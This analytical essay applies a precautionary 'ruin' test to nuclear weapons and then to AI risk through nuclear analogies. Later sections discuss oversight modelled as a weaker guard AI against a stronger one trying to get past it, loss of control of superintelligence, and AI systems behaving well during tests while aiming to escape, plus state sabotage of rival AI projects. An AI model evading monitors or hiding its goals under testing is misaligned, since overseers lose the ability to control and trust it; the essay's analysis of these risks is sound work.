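In a 2025 report, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described their reasoning about nuclear weapons in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team supposed that an AI system had the goal of killing everyone and could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads.

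They concluded that a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with nuclear weapons would probably fail. People are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Even if the bombs fell on the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The world also has too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. An ordinary nuclear war would presumably kill fewer people than a deliberate attempt at extinction, because the attackers would be trying to win and would keep some weapons back.

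Vermeer's team at RAND counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a permanent collapse would not have qualified. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* quotes the team's conclusion that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk", which critics from the Existential Risk Observatory called "hardly comforting". The RAND researchers also warned that survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people were left to repopulate the Earth, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

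Estimates based on today's weapons could also go out of date. Jeffrey Ladish, who argued in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* (2020) that the direct risk is very low, agreed with a reader that larger or different arsenals could raise it. Countries have built more warheads before, and they could build ones that produce longer-lasting fallout, although he thought this unlikely.

### Soot, trade and social order

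Much of the disagreement is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. If little did, even in a large war, the main danger to distant countries would be the economic shock, but if 150 teragrams did, most of the survivors would depend on a few southern regions. Toon's abstract lists measurements that would help. Satellites can now measure the type and volume of buildings, which would improve estimates of how much fuel cities contain. Aircraft could study how wildfire smoke rises. Nobody has yet measured the smoke from burning buildings to find out what it is made of. Toon complains that no US federal agency has set up a research programme, and that scientists have written thousands of papers on the end of the dinosaurs but only tens on what a nuclear war might do to humanity.

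It is uncertain what would happen to trade after a nuclear war, and more soot data would not settle the question. New Zealand is a good test case because it appears on nearly every list of refuges. It might be able to grow enough food for its people in a nuclear winter, but it imports all of its refined fuel, and without diesel and fertiliser its farms would produce much less. A 2024 policy brief from the Toda Peace Institute, which Stoutland and colleagues cite, found that losing trade, finance and digital services would severely test even a society like New Zealand's. Optimists reply that farming and food transport need only a small share of a country's fuel, and that farmers could grow enough biofuel to supply it. This is one of the few parts of the dispute that a government could investigate now, by checking its fuel stocks and trying out substitutes. In 2025, a University of Maryland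 team led by Steve Fetter received a grant to study how limited nuclear use would damage infrastructure and institutions in attacked countries.

Social order is harder to study. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after disasters instead of looting, but those people mostly expect help to arrive. Rodriguez thinks that survivors of a global collapse would fight until there was enough food for everyone left, then largely stop, because further fighting would be more dangerous than sharing. That assumes people who had just been killing each other for food would act rationally. *A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* suggests that even one nuclear attack could weaken norms against violence around the world and, at worst, lead to collapse without another nuclear explosion. It also argues that nobody can put a meaningful probability on this because there is almost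 no relevant data. Past famines and civil wars provide some evidence about how people behave when food runs out, but none was global.

### When a damaged civilisation counts as lost

The two sides can agree on all of this and still disagree about what counts as recovery. The Cold War economists also used different measures, with some looking at the return of national output and others at the return of industry or a functioning society. The ruin test uses a much lower standard, under which a civilisation that went back to hand farming for 2,000 years and then industrialised again would have recovered, despite the hardship of those years.

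Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, so the evidence has to be about whether anything would permanently prevent recovery. Soot would not, because nearly all of it would be gone within about 15 years. Lost knowledge probably would not either, because many books and machines would survive outside the bombed areas. A shortage of cheap energy is a more plausible obstacle, since people have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil. People invented farming separately in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could develop it again if they had to. But industry began only once and then spread, so we don't know how likely it would be to happen again.

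Civilisation could also survive in a permanently worse form. One commenter on the essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect. They say a war could wreck international cooperation and liberal democracy, lead to the release of biological weapons, or help to bring about terrible regimes that last forever. 80,000 Hours also thinks the indirect risk is larger, at about ten times the direct risk. Neither RAND nor Rodriguez estimated the indirect risk. Rodriguez left permanent stagnation and lasting tyranny for separate work, so her low estimate of the chance of extinction within a generation does not cover those outcomes.

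## Whether nuclear weapons count as a systemic risk of ruin

The evidence on smoke, escalation, proliferation and recovery is enough to apply the ruin test to nuclear weapons. The argument for precaution has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A large nuclear war is possible.
2. Its harm would spread across the world.
3. That harm could be irreversible.
4. Therefore precaution is decisive, and ordinary benefits cannot outweigh the risk.

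### How secure the premises are

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Thousands of warheads are ready for use, and research on escalation describes several ways a small war could become a large one. Proliferation supports the premise less strongly. A new nuclear state adds another place where a war could start, but its first few dozen weapons would be too few for a large war on their own. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) includes small nuclear wars because they make larger ones more likely.

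People disagree far more about how likely a large war is. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy thought the chance of the Soviets going to war was between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in 100. The premise is only that a large war is possible, so it holds on either estimate.

Nuclear winter is the main support for the second premise. That premise is fairly secure for a war with thousands of weapons and much less secure for a war with a hundred. Even if rain removed most of the soot, a large war could still do worldwide harm by wrecking trade.

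The third premise is the weakest. Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four ways people have thought nuclear weapons might end humanity. In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether an atomic bomb could set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. After the war people feared worldwide fallout, then in the 1970s the loss of the ozone layer, and most recently nuclear winter. Scouras thinks the first three fears were mistaken and that few scientists expect the fourth to cause extinction. He concludes that there is "simply no credible scenario" in which too few people survive to repopulate the Earth.

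The same history also gives reason for caution. Scouras notes that the danger of fallout was a surprise after the bombing of Japan, as was the strong electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude test in 1962. He also says researchers can estimate only a lower bound on the consequences of a nuclear war, and that the true consequences may be much worse. That makes it hard to rule out extinction altogether.

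80,000 Hours and Toby Ord put the chance of ruin from nuclear war very low, but not at zero. Taleb and colleagues exempt risks that are practically zero, but that exemption doesn't apply here because the Earth has never been through a war with thousands of nuclear weapons. The third premise therefore holds, but only because the test is whether ruin is possible, not whether it is likely.

The premise would be easier to defend if ruin included the permanent loss of one country. The opening of the 2014 paper allows this reading, because it refers to protecting society as a whole "or a significant segment of it". But then a reactor accident that permanently emptied a small country might also count as ruin, which would undermine the paper's conclusion about nuclear power.

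### One warhead or twelve thousand

The result also depends on what exactly is being classified.

| What is classified | How far the harm could spread | Could it be ruin? | Is precaution decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead | One city and its surroundings, unless it starts a larger war | No | No |
| One arsenal of about 100 weapons | Possibly the whole world, depending on how much fuel the cities contain | Very unlikely | Probably not |
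| All arsenals together | The whole world | Possibly | Yes, if the third premise holds |
| The policy of keeping them | The whole world, with a new exposure every year | Possibly | It depends on the alternative |

A single bomb could have caused ruin only by igniting the atmosphere. Physicists calculated before the first test that this was virtually impossible, and countries have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests without this happening.

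Taleb and colleagues set a condition about quantity for nuclear energy, which could help with the rows in between. Applying it to weapons would mean finding the number of explosions below which the harm would stay local.

Based on the famine studies, a rough, provisional limit is 5 teragrams of soot in the upper atmosphere, because a war that produced that much would still leave enough food for everyone if countries shared it. In the scenarios with 100-kiloton weapons, the average weapon adds about 0.15 teragrams in a war with 250 weapons, 0.09 in a war with 500 and 0.03 in a war with 4,400. At those rates, roughly 35, 50 or 150 weapons used on cities would reach the limit. The lowest figure is the safest guide, because the first bombs in a war could fall on the places with the most to burn.

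This calculation uses the high estimates of soot. If the Los Alamos team is right about how little fuel burns, the limit could be far higher. But 5 teragrams would reduce harvests and damage the ozone layer worldwide, so a limit that kept the harm local would have to be lower. The calculation also leaves out damage to trade, which depends more on which ports, refineries and financial centres are hit than on how many bombs fall.

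The limit applies to all the explosions in a war, whoever causes them, because the smoke ends up in the same stratosphere. Nine countries with 50 weapons each would have 450 between them. A government cannot make its arsenal safe by keeping it small if other governments don't do the same.

Deterrence also makes it hard to stay below such a limit. Scouras points out that deterrence depends on how many warheads would reach their targets in a retaliatory strike, which is far fewer than the total. Some are in storage, an enemy's first strike could destroy others, and some of the rest would fail or be shot down. Planners therefore worry about the smallest number that might get through, whereas the danger from smoke depends on the largest. A country that wanted 50 warheads to survive a surprise attack might build 200, and nearly all 200 could arrive if it fired first. Missile submarines would narrow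 the gap, since more of their weapons would survive. Supporters of minimum deterrence think an arsenal in the hundreds is enough to deter Russia. That is far smaller than the current American arsenal, but still above this rough limit.

### Taleb's remarks on nuclear weapons

In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a chapter for a Nobel symposium, Cirillo and Taleb explain that their uncorrected curve for war deaths, taken literally, would mean that a single event could annihilate humanity at any moment: "A nuclear holocaust, or even worse." On the curve corrected for the size of the world population, about one conflict in a thousand kills at least 800 million people. Scaling past death tolls up to today's population raises that figure to about 4.75 billion. Both figures are extrapolations, and even the larger one falls short of extinction.

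Cirillo and Taleb also write in the chapter that if there had been a nuclear war in 1960, they would not have been around to discuss it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is less reassuring because people can study the record only if they survived. Cirillo and Taleb criticise the claim that violence has declined even though the risk of extreme wars may not have, comparing it to saying that nuclear weapons are very safe because "they only kill a small percentage of the time".

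In a Bloomberg television interview about North Korea, Taleb considered terrorism and pandemics greater risks to the United States than a North Korean missile, according to NYU Tandon's *'Black Swan' Writer Taleb Downplays North Korean Nuclear Threat*. "Nuclear is something we're good at, the military's good at," he said.

Taleb's view of pandemics fits the ruin test, because a disease spreads by itself, while the damage from one missile stays local unless people respond with more missiles. His confidence in the military fits less well. The 2014 paper compares arguments from past success to calling Russian roulette safe because the last shot did not kill anyone. Taleb does not say in any of these remarks whether the world's arsenals belong in the fourth quadrant, where the precautionary principle applies.

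### Harm that someone intends

One objection is that the test is meant to guard against unexpected side effects, whereas the harm weapons do is intended. Governments already have other ways to limit intended harm, such as treaties, the laws of war and threats of retaliation.

But the harm that could amount to ruin would be unintended. Smoke in the stratosphere would be a side effect of attacking an enemy, and no government builds nuclear weapons to starve neutral countries or its own people. According to Scouras, the US Defense Department does not consider nuclear winter in its policy or military planning. The department does argue that nuclear winter helps deterrence by making war even more horrific, which comes close to making the side effect part of the threat.

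The objection is even weaker against the policy of keeping nuclear weapons. A government that relies on deterrence wants to prevent war, so war would be the unwanted side effect of its policy. Taleb and colleagues also say that precaution covers potential global harm whether or not its probability is known, so the harm does not have to be a surprise.

Intention makes one practical difference, because an attack, unlike an accident, can be aimed where it would do the most harm. A military planner may choose the most crowded cities, which also hold a lot of fuel for fires. But people who choose targets can also decide to spare cities.

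The burden of proof is harder to place on nuclear states than on crop developers. A regulator can refuse to approve a crop until its developer shows that it is safe, but nuclear weapons already exist, and no authority can make the nine governments that have them prove that keeping them is safe. Nye (2022) notes in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* that none of the nine was among the 86 signatories when a United Nations treaty banning the weapons came into force in 2021.

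### Doubt about the soot

Taleb and colleagues argue that doubt about a model is a reason for more caution, because it widens the range of possible outcomes and includes more of the very bad ones. Critics of nuclear winter research take the opposite view, treating uncertain estimates of soot as a reason to give the danger less weight. Taleb and colleagues add that the extra uncertainty matters little where tails are thin, since raising the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ multiplies it by ten billion but leaves it negligible. An increase does matter when tails are fat, because the chance of ruin is already large enough.

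Suppose the middle estimate for a large war is 15 teragrams and ruin becomes possible at 150. Suppose also that there are about two chances in three that the true amount is within a factor of three of the estimate, with errors following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance of reaching 150 teragrams is then about 1.8%. If the middle estimate stays the same but is less reliable, so that the factor is ten instead of three, the chance rises to about 16%.

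However, the critics also have evidence from the Los Alamos simulations that there would be less soot, at least in a small war. If similar work on a large war lowered the middle estimate to 1.5 teragrams and left the uncertainty at a factor of three, the chance of reaching 150 teragrams would fall to about 1 in 70,000. If that work also widened the uncertainty to a factor of ten, the chance would be 2.3%, slightly higher than at the start.

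Criticism of the soot estimates is therefore a reason for caution if it shows that they are unreliable, but a reason to worry less if it shows that they are too high. Many criticisms do some of both. For anyone who already expects a large war to produce more than 150 teragrams of soot, greater uncertainty is also a reason to worry less, because a wider range includes more of the milder outcomes.

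### If disarming could also lead to ruin

Deterrence is the most difficult case for the test. *The Logic of Deterrence* (Kenny, 2021), a Cold War text put online that year, describes two sides of a debate that agree a nuclear war would be a disaster. One side wants to abolish nuclear weapons because it believes nobody could sanely or morally use them in a war. The other wants to keep and modernise them because it sees deterrence as the only safe way to prevent such a war.

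In Next Big Idea Club's *5 Chilling Realities That Bring Nuclear Threat Close to Home*, the science writer Mark Lynas argues that only a world without nuclear weapons can make the worst outcome impossible. Taleb and colleagues similarly advise changing the available choices so that ruin is no longer possible. But people would still know how to build the bomb after abolition, and Scouras doubts that abolition would reduce the risk to zero. Nye argues that lowering the chance of an all-out catastrophe requires accepting some risk.

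Scouras explains why cutting arsenals might backfire. Deterrence depends on the fear that any use of nuclear weapons could grow into a catastrophe. If smaller arsenals made that catastrophe less severe, leaders might fear it less and take more risks. He presents this as a possibility and says nobody knows whether cuts would raise or lower the overall risk.

If both keeping and cutting the weapons carry some chance of ruin, infinite costs cannot rank the two options, but their total probabilities of ruin can. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a nuclear war and *r* the chance that such a war ends in ruin. The chance of ruin over *n* years is then

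1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

The inputs in the following table are only illustrations. For present arsenals, *p* is 0.5%. Scouras (2020, corrected version) reports Martin Hellman's estimate that the yearly risk of a crisis like the Cuban one leading to nuclear use is between 0.2% and 1%. The value of *r* is one in 200, the highest figure implied by Ord's estimate and the range from 80,000 Hours. Both versions of the cuts make war three times as likely.

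| | Yearly chance of war | Chance that a war is ruin | At least one war in a century | Ruin within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep present arsenals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 39% | 0.25% |
| Cuts that make ruin ten times less likely in a war | 1.5% | 0.05% | 78% | 0.075% |
| Cuts that make ruin half as likely in a war | 1.5% | 0.25% | 78% | 0.37% |

By this standard, the deeper cuts are better than doing nothing and the shallower ones are worse. In general, cuts reduce the risk of ruin if they lower the chance that a war is ruinous by a larger factor than they raise the chance of war. Cuts that leave enough weapons for a severe nuclear winter could therefore be the worst choice, because they might weaken deterrence without removing much of the danger.

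The second row also shows the downside of putting the prevention of ruin first. The deeper cuts lower the chance of ruin by less than a fifth of a percentage point, but they double the chance of a war that might kill millions of people. Many people would reject that tradeoff, and it is hard to call them unreasonable when the inputs are so uncertain.

The assumption that cuts would make war more likely may also be wrong. Supporters of nuclear weapons often point to a graph in the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, in which war deaths fall sharply after 1945. Scouras reports that he and other researchers could not reproduce the graph from the information in its cited source, and that it grouped years into periods of unequal length. In their corrected version, yearly deaths since the Second World War, as a share of world population, are similar to those in many earlier periods. Quiet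 periods have also often followed major wars. The graph is therefore poor evidence that deterrence has worked, though none of this shows that it has failed.

Taleb and colleagues generally prefer removing the source of a threat to adding something new to counter it, because additions have unforeseen effects. This preference favours cutting nuclear arsenals. Nuclear weapons were an addition, and states now keep them partly to prevent large conventional wars. Humanity recovered from the Second World War but might not recover from a large nuclear war, so on this reasoning governments have reduced a recoverable danger by creating a possibly irrecoverable one. But the preference is less helpful now that rivals rely on these weapons, because removing them could also have unforeseen effects. Taleb and colleagues also do not oppose military protection in general, and remark that nobody takes a day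 without war as proof that a country needs no army.

### Dupuy's doubts about deterrence

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy doubts that deterrence is the main reason there has been no nuclear war since 1945. He argues in *The War That Must Not Occur* that the threat of retaliation is not credible, because retaliating after the missiles have landed would start a suicidal escalation, and the attacker may expect the victim to hold back.

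Dupuy also argues that states have rarely practised pure deterrence, which would require each side to leave itself open to attack so that the other could be sure it would never strike first. Armed forces, whose job is to defend their countries, do not want to leave them exposed. But missile defences are dangerous under deterrence, because a country that expects to survive retaliation has less reason not to attack. Dupuy thinks nuclear weapons have made a first strike more likely, since each side is tempted to respond to an attack before it happens, which he calls "retaliation in advance".

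If Dupuy is right, *p* is higher with present arsenals than their defenders believe, and the case for cuts is stronger. But he sets a stricter condition for deterrence than most. Kenneth Waltz argued that even a small chance of losing its cities is enough to stop an attacker, in which case the attacker need not be certain of retaliation. Dupuy also suggests that luck has prevented disaster so far and must run out, "not least because this should have happened long ago". That does not follow, because a long run of luck doesn't by itself make the next year more dangerous.

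Dupuy's more original proposal is to treat nuclear catastrophe as bound to happen while believing that people may be able to postpone it forever. He thinks that people who see it as only possible will not be motivated enough to prevent it. This resembles Taleb and colleagues' advice to treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, and it seems to share the same problem, because if every option ends in catastrophe, there is no reason to choose one over another.

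The options can still be compared by how long they postpone ruin. If the yearly chance of ruin is constant, the average wait for it is 1/(*pr*) years. With the numbers in the table, that is 40,000 years for present arsenals, about 133,000 for the deeper cuts and about 27,000 for the shallower ones. Ruin is certain eventually in all three cases, but ranking the options by average wait gives the same order as before.

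Better warning systems and reliable communication between enemies could lower the chance of an accidental war without changing how many weapons each side has, so they might avoid the conflict between smaller arsenals and stronger deterrence. Scouras favours slow, measured cuts that keep the United States level with its largest rival, and regards complete abolition as an untested gamble. He also says experts disagree about making countries less dependent on launching missiles on warning of an attack.

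## What writers on AI risk take from the bomb

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may mean that it could kill as many people, that a single mistake could be irreversible, or that rival states are racing to build it. Some of these claims have nothing to do with ruin. A comparison supports the case for ruin only if it gives a reason to think that harm from AI would spread through a whole system or be irreversible.

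Scholars often make this comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 English-language works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements, or safety rules within a country. She left out passing comparisons and included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. Her review covers nuclear technology in general and the Cold War as well as the bomb.

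Much of this writing does not depend on AI and the bomb being closely alike. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Ord concluded that AI developers could not count on a long lead over their rivals, so they should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI. This lesson about secrecy does not depend on the bomb's destructive power, or on its harm being irreversible or spreading systemically.

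### A priority alongside nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023, makes the best-known comparison. It calls on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories have studied nuclear war, including Alan Robock, who helped to revive research on nuclear winter, and Martin Hellman, who has estimated the yearly risk of nuclear use.

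The sentence is more cautious than people often remember, because two dangers can both deserve priority even if one is much larger or works in a completely different way. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. Critics, including the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, objected early on that AI could not yet do damage of this kind, but the signatories were worried about future systems.

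The statement's comparison with nuclear war implies that harm from AI would be far-reaching and systemic, but the statement doesn't explain how that harm would spread. The idea that the harm would be irreversible comes instead from the word "extinction", which the signatories apply only to AI. Someone who expects humanity to recover from a nuclear war could therefore sign the statement without contradiction.

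Some signatories have since estimated the risk, and in September 2026 their estimates reached a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported this figure alongside Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes extinction. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though that need not mean extinction.

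These figures are far higher than most estimates for nuclear war. Hinton's range for AI is 100 to 200 times Ord's one-in-1,000 estimate for nuclear war. If Hinton is right, comparing AI to nuclear war understates AI's risk. But neither number comes from a calculation, and Axios notes that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Axios explained why a 10% risk alarms people by pointing to planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, from which almost nobody would accept such odds, rather than to the bomb. This compares safety standards and involves neither feature of ruin, since a plane crash is local however strict the rules are.

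### The fear that the air would burn

A nuclear explosion that ignited the atmosphere would have been ruin in the strictest sense. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, described how the idea arose. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. The bomb's heat might fuse pairs of nitrogen nuclei into oxygen and carbon. The energy released could heat more air and keep the reaction going until it had consumed the atmosphere.

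Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. His calculations quickly persuaded Teller and later Oppenheimer. Compton never saw them, according to Bethe, and went on worrying.

The story of Compton's threshold comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, which says that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He wrote that ignition is "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

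The number has also changed in retellings. Horgan gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, 90 times higher, and calls the story apocryphal. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) keeps Buck's figure but places the exchange after the defeat of Germany, although Bethe dated Oppenheimer's visit to 1942. So the story is poor evidence of what anyone decided during the war.

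A threshold of this kind could still be a sensible rule. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting later generations. A threshold separates tiny risks from large ones, which a rule that treats ruin as infinitely bad does not, but someone has to choose and justify the number.

### The calculation and its margin

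Emil Konopinski worked on the problem at Los Alamos before the first nuclear test, codenamed Trinity, in July 1945. He, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946. A fire in the air can spread only if the hot region gains energy from fusion at least as fast as it loses energy. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they move through the hot air. Most of this radiation escapes, because air is very transparent to it. The physicists compared the two rates:

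safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

If the factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski and his colleagues made the most dangerous assumption they could, that the nuclei fused practically whenever they touched. They also assumed that each fusion released a lot of energy. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains fell quickly as the temperature rose, which they called the "only disquieting feature". Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their lowest ratio as about 1.6, which means fusion would have had to release about 60% more energy than in their worst case to match the losses.

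That low point is at more than 100 billion degrees, and no bomb of the time could have heated enough air to that temperature. They estimated that a fission bomb would have needed about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material, used with perfect efficiency. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a large enough volume of hot air, electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with light, a process Compton himself had discovered in the 1920s.

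The three physicists still saw a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work on the question because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore asked what it would take to make the planet burn. They found that the oceans could sustain a reaction if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

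Of all the comparisons with the bomb, the one with atmospheric ignition comes closest to meeting the ruin test, because a burning atmosphere would have spread harm everywhere and left nobody to recover. Konopinski's team checked directly for systemic spread by calculating whether the reaction could spread through the air, and concluded that it almost certainly could not.

### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

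Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on AI companies to do something similar before they build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He wants them to calculate the probability that people would lose control of it. In a 2025 paper, Engels, Tegmark and colleagues call this probability the Compton constant. They model oversight as a contest between a weaker AI system acting as a guard and a stronger one trying to get past it. They hope that more realistic versions of such contests would give an estimate of the constant.

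They also consider what happens if developers take the same gamble repeatedly. Let *p* be the Compton constant and τ the time between one gamble and the next. If any failure is permanent, the chance of still having control after a time *t* is

(1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

If each gamble carries the same probability *p* of losing control of AI, the chance of keeping control through *n* gambles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If developers take one gamble a year, that chance falls to one half after about six and a half years when *p* is 10%, and after about 231,000 years when *p* is three in a million.

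The formula treats each gamble as independent. That may be wrong for AI, and it would certainly have been wrong for ignition. If physics did not allow the air to burn in 1945, it did not allow it in later tests of similar bombs either. Likewise, a sound method of controlling AI may keep working for many systems, and a hidden flaw could affect them all. Early results would then be evidence about later ones, provided that humanity survived the first failure.

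Nobody can currently calculate *p* for AI the way Konopinski's team calculated their safety factor. The team knew which processes would add energy to the air and which would remove it, and they had a formula for each. Where they lacked a measurement, they could use a value that was almost certainly too high. AI researchers have no agreed list of the processes that determine whether a system escapes control, and no known upper limit for the ones they do not understand.

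Experiments are also harder with AI. Physicists could measure nuclear reactions a few particles at a time without endangering the atmosphere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of AI self-improvement at full scale without risking the disaster they were testing for. Results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. An AI system with the goal of escaping would also have a reason to behave well during a test, whereas a nitrogen nucleus behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

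With no method for calculating the risk, experts give very different estimates. According to Engels and colleagues, Hinton and the computing pioneer Alan Turing thought loss of control likely enough to be the default outcome, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the probability negligible. Amodei's estimate in 2023 was 10 to 20%. Averaging these opinions would not produce anything like the 1946 result, because the physicists mainly found a margin of safety, not a probability. The only remaining chance of ignition was that their argument contained a mistake. An AI company would need a comparably strong argument before it could meaningfully estimate the chance that the argument was wrong.

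Engels and colleagues also point to numerical limits in other industries. One US standard for reactors is a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. That limit is about 33 times Compton's figure for a single test, but a looser limit is reasonable if the damage stays local. Engineers can estimate such a rate from the failure records of pumps, valves and other parts. No developer has comparable records for controlling superintelligence, because nobody has yet had to do it.

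Even a reliable Compton constant would not be the probability of extinction, because people might survive losing control of an AI system, and might regain it. If the atmosphere had ignited, everyone would have died. In the row of September 2026, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that without better alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently. Axios quotes him as adding that "most people could die". Permanent loss of control could count as ruin even if many people lived, because they might never again be able to decide their own future. Tegmark's comparison treats loss of control as something that would spread and be irreversible, as ignition would have been, but for AI both are still assumptions.

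### Rivals that sabotage each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* also compares AI with the stand-off between nuclear powers. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Under mutual assured destruction, each side holds back from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a similar balance already exists for superintelligence, and call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tries to build superintelligence on its own must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

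The rivals have a motive whatever they think will happen. If the state loses control of its system, the whole world is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of possible responses:

1. spying on the developers
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
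4. physical attacks on the same targets
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

They expect physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, since large projects are hard to protect. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and insiders and hackers could still get at it. To keep the balance stable, they want states to make clear what they would attack and to accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with many of their missile silos.

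*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into steps. China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. It would therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. This prediction about what governments will do is separate from the recommendation that the two countries advance slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the result too dangerous to encourage.

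Critics mainly object that MAIM has no clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that mutual assured destruction works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. The step from acceptable AI to a dangerous project is much harder to see, since one large training run looks much like another from outside. Under the proposal, a project becomes a target as soon as any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, so a government cannot reliably stay below the limit, which depends entirely on its rival's judgment. MIRI, an institute that studies extreme risks from AI, similarly finds in *Refining MAIM* that the plan in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

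Another difficulty is that too much security could undermine deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the leading projects would need enough security to keep their systems from terrorists and other private groups, but not so much that rival states could no longer monitor and sabotage the projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to an AI race but warns that if security became too good, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the balance dangerously unstable.

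Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states capable of sabotage would probably threaten it anyway, so they hope for measures that would make those threats more stable. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks governments could simply choose a world without such threats. It is a weaker answer to the objection about red lines, because states with strong motives to deter each other can still misread what the other side is doing, as they have in nuclear crises.

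MAIM borrows the relationship between enemies from the bomb, but not systemic spread or irreversibility. That relationship would be much the same if superintelligence threatened only the enemies' power and nobody's life. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, does say that losing control of AI could end humanity, but it argues for that separately. The nuclear danger also remains, since the states most likely to attack each other's data centres have nuclear weapons, and such an attack could start an escalation.

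### Closer to nuclear winter than to nuclear war

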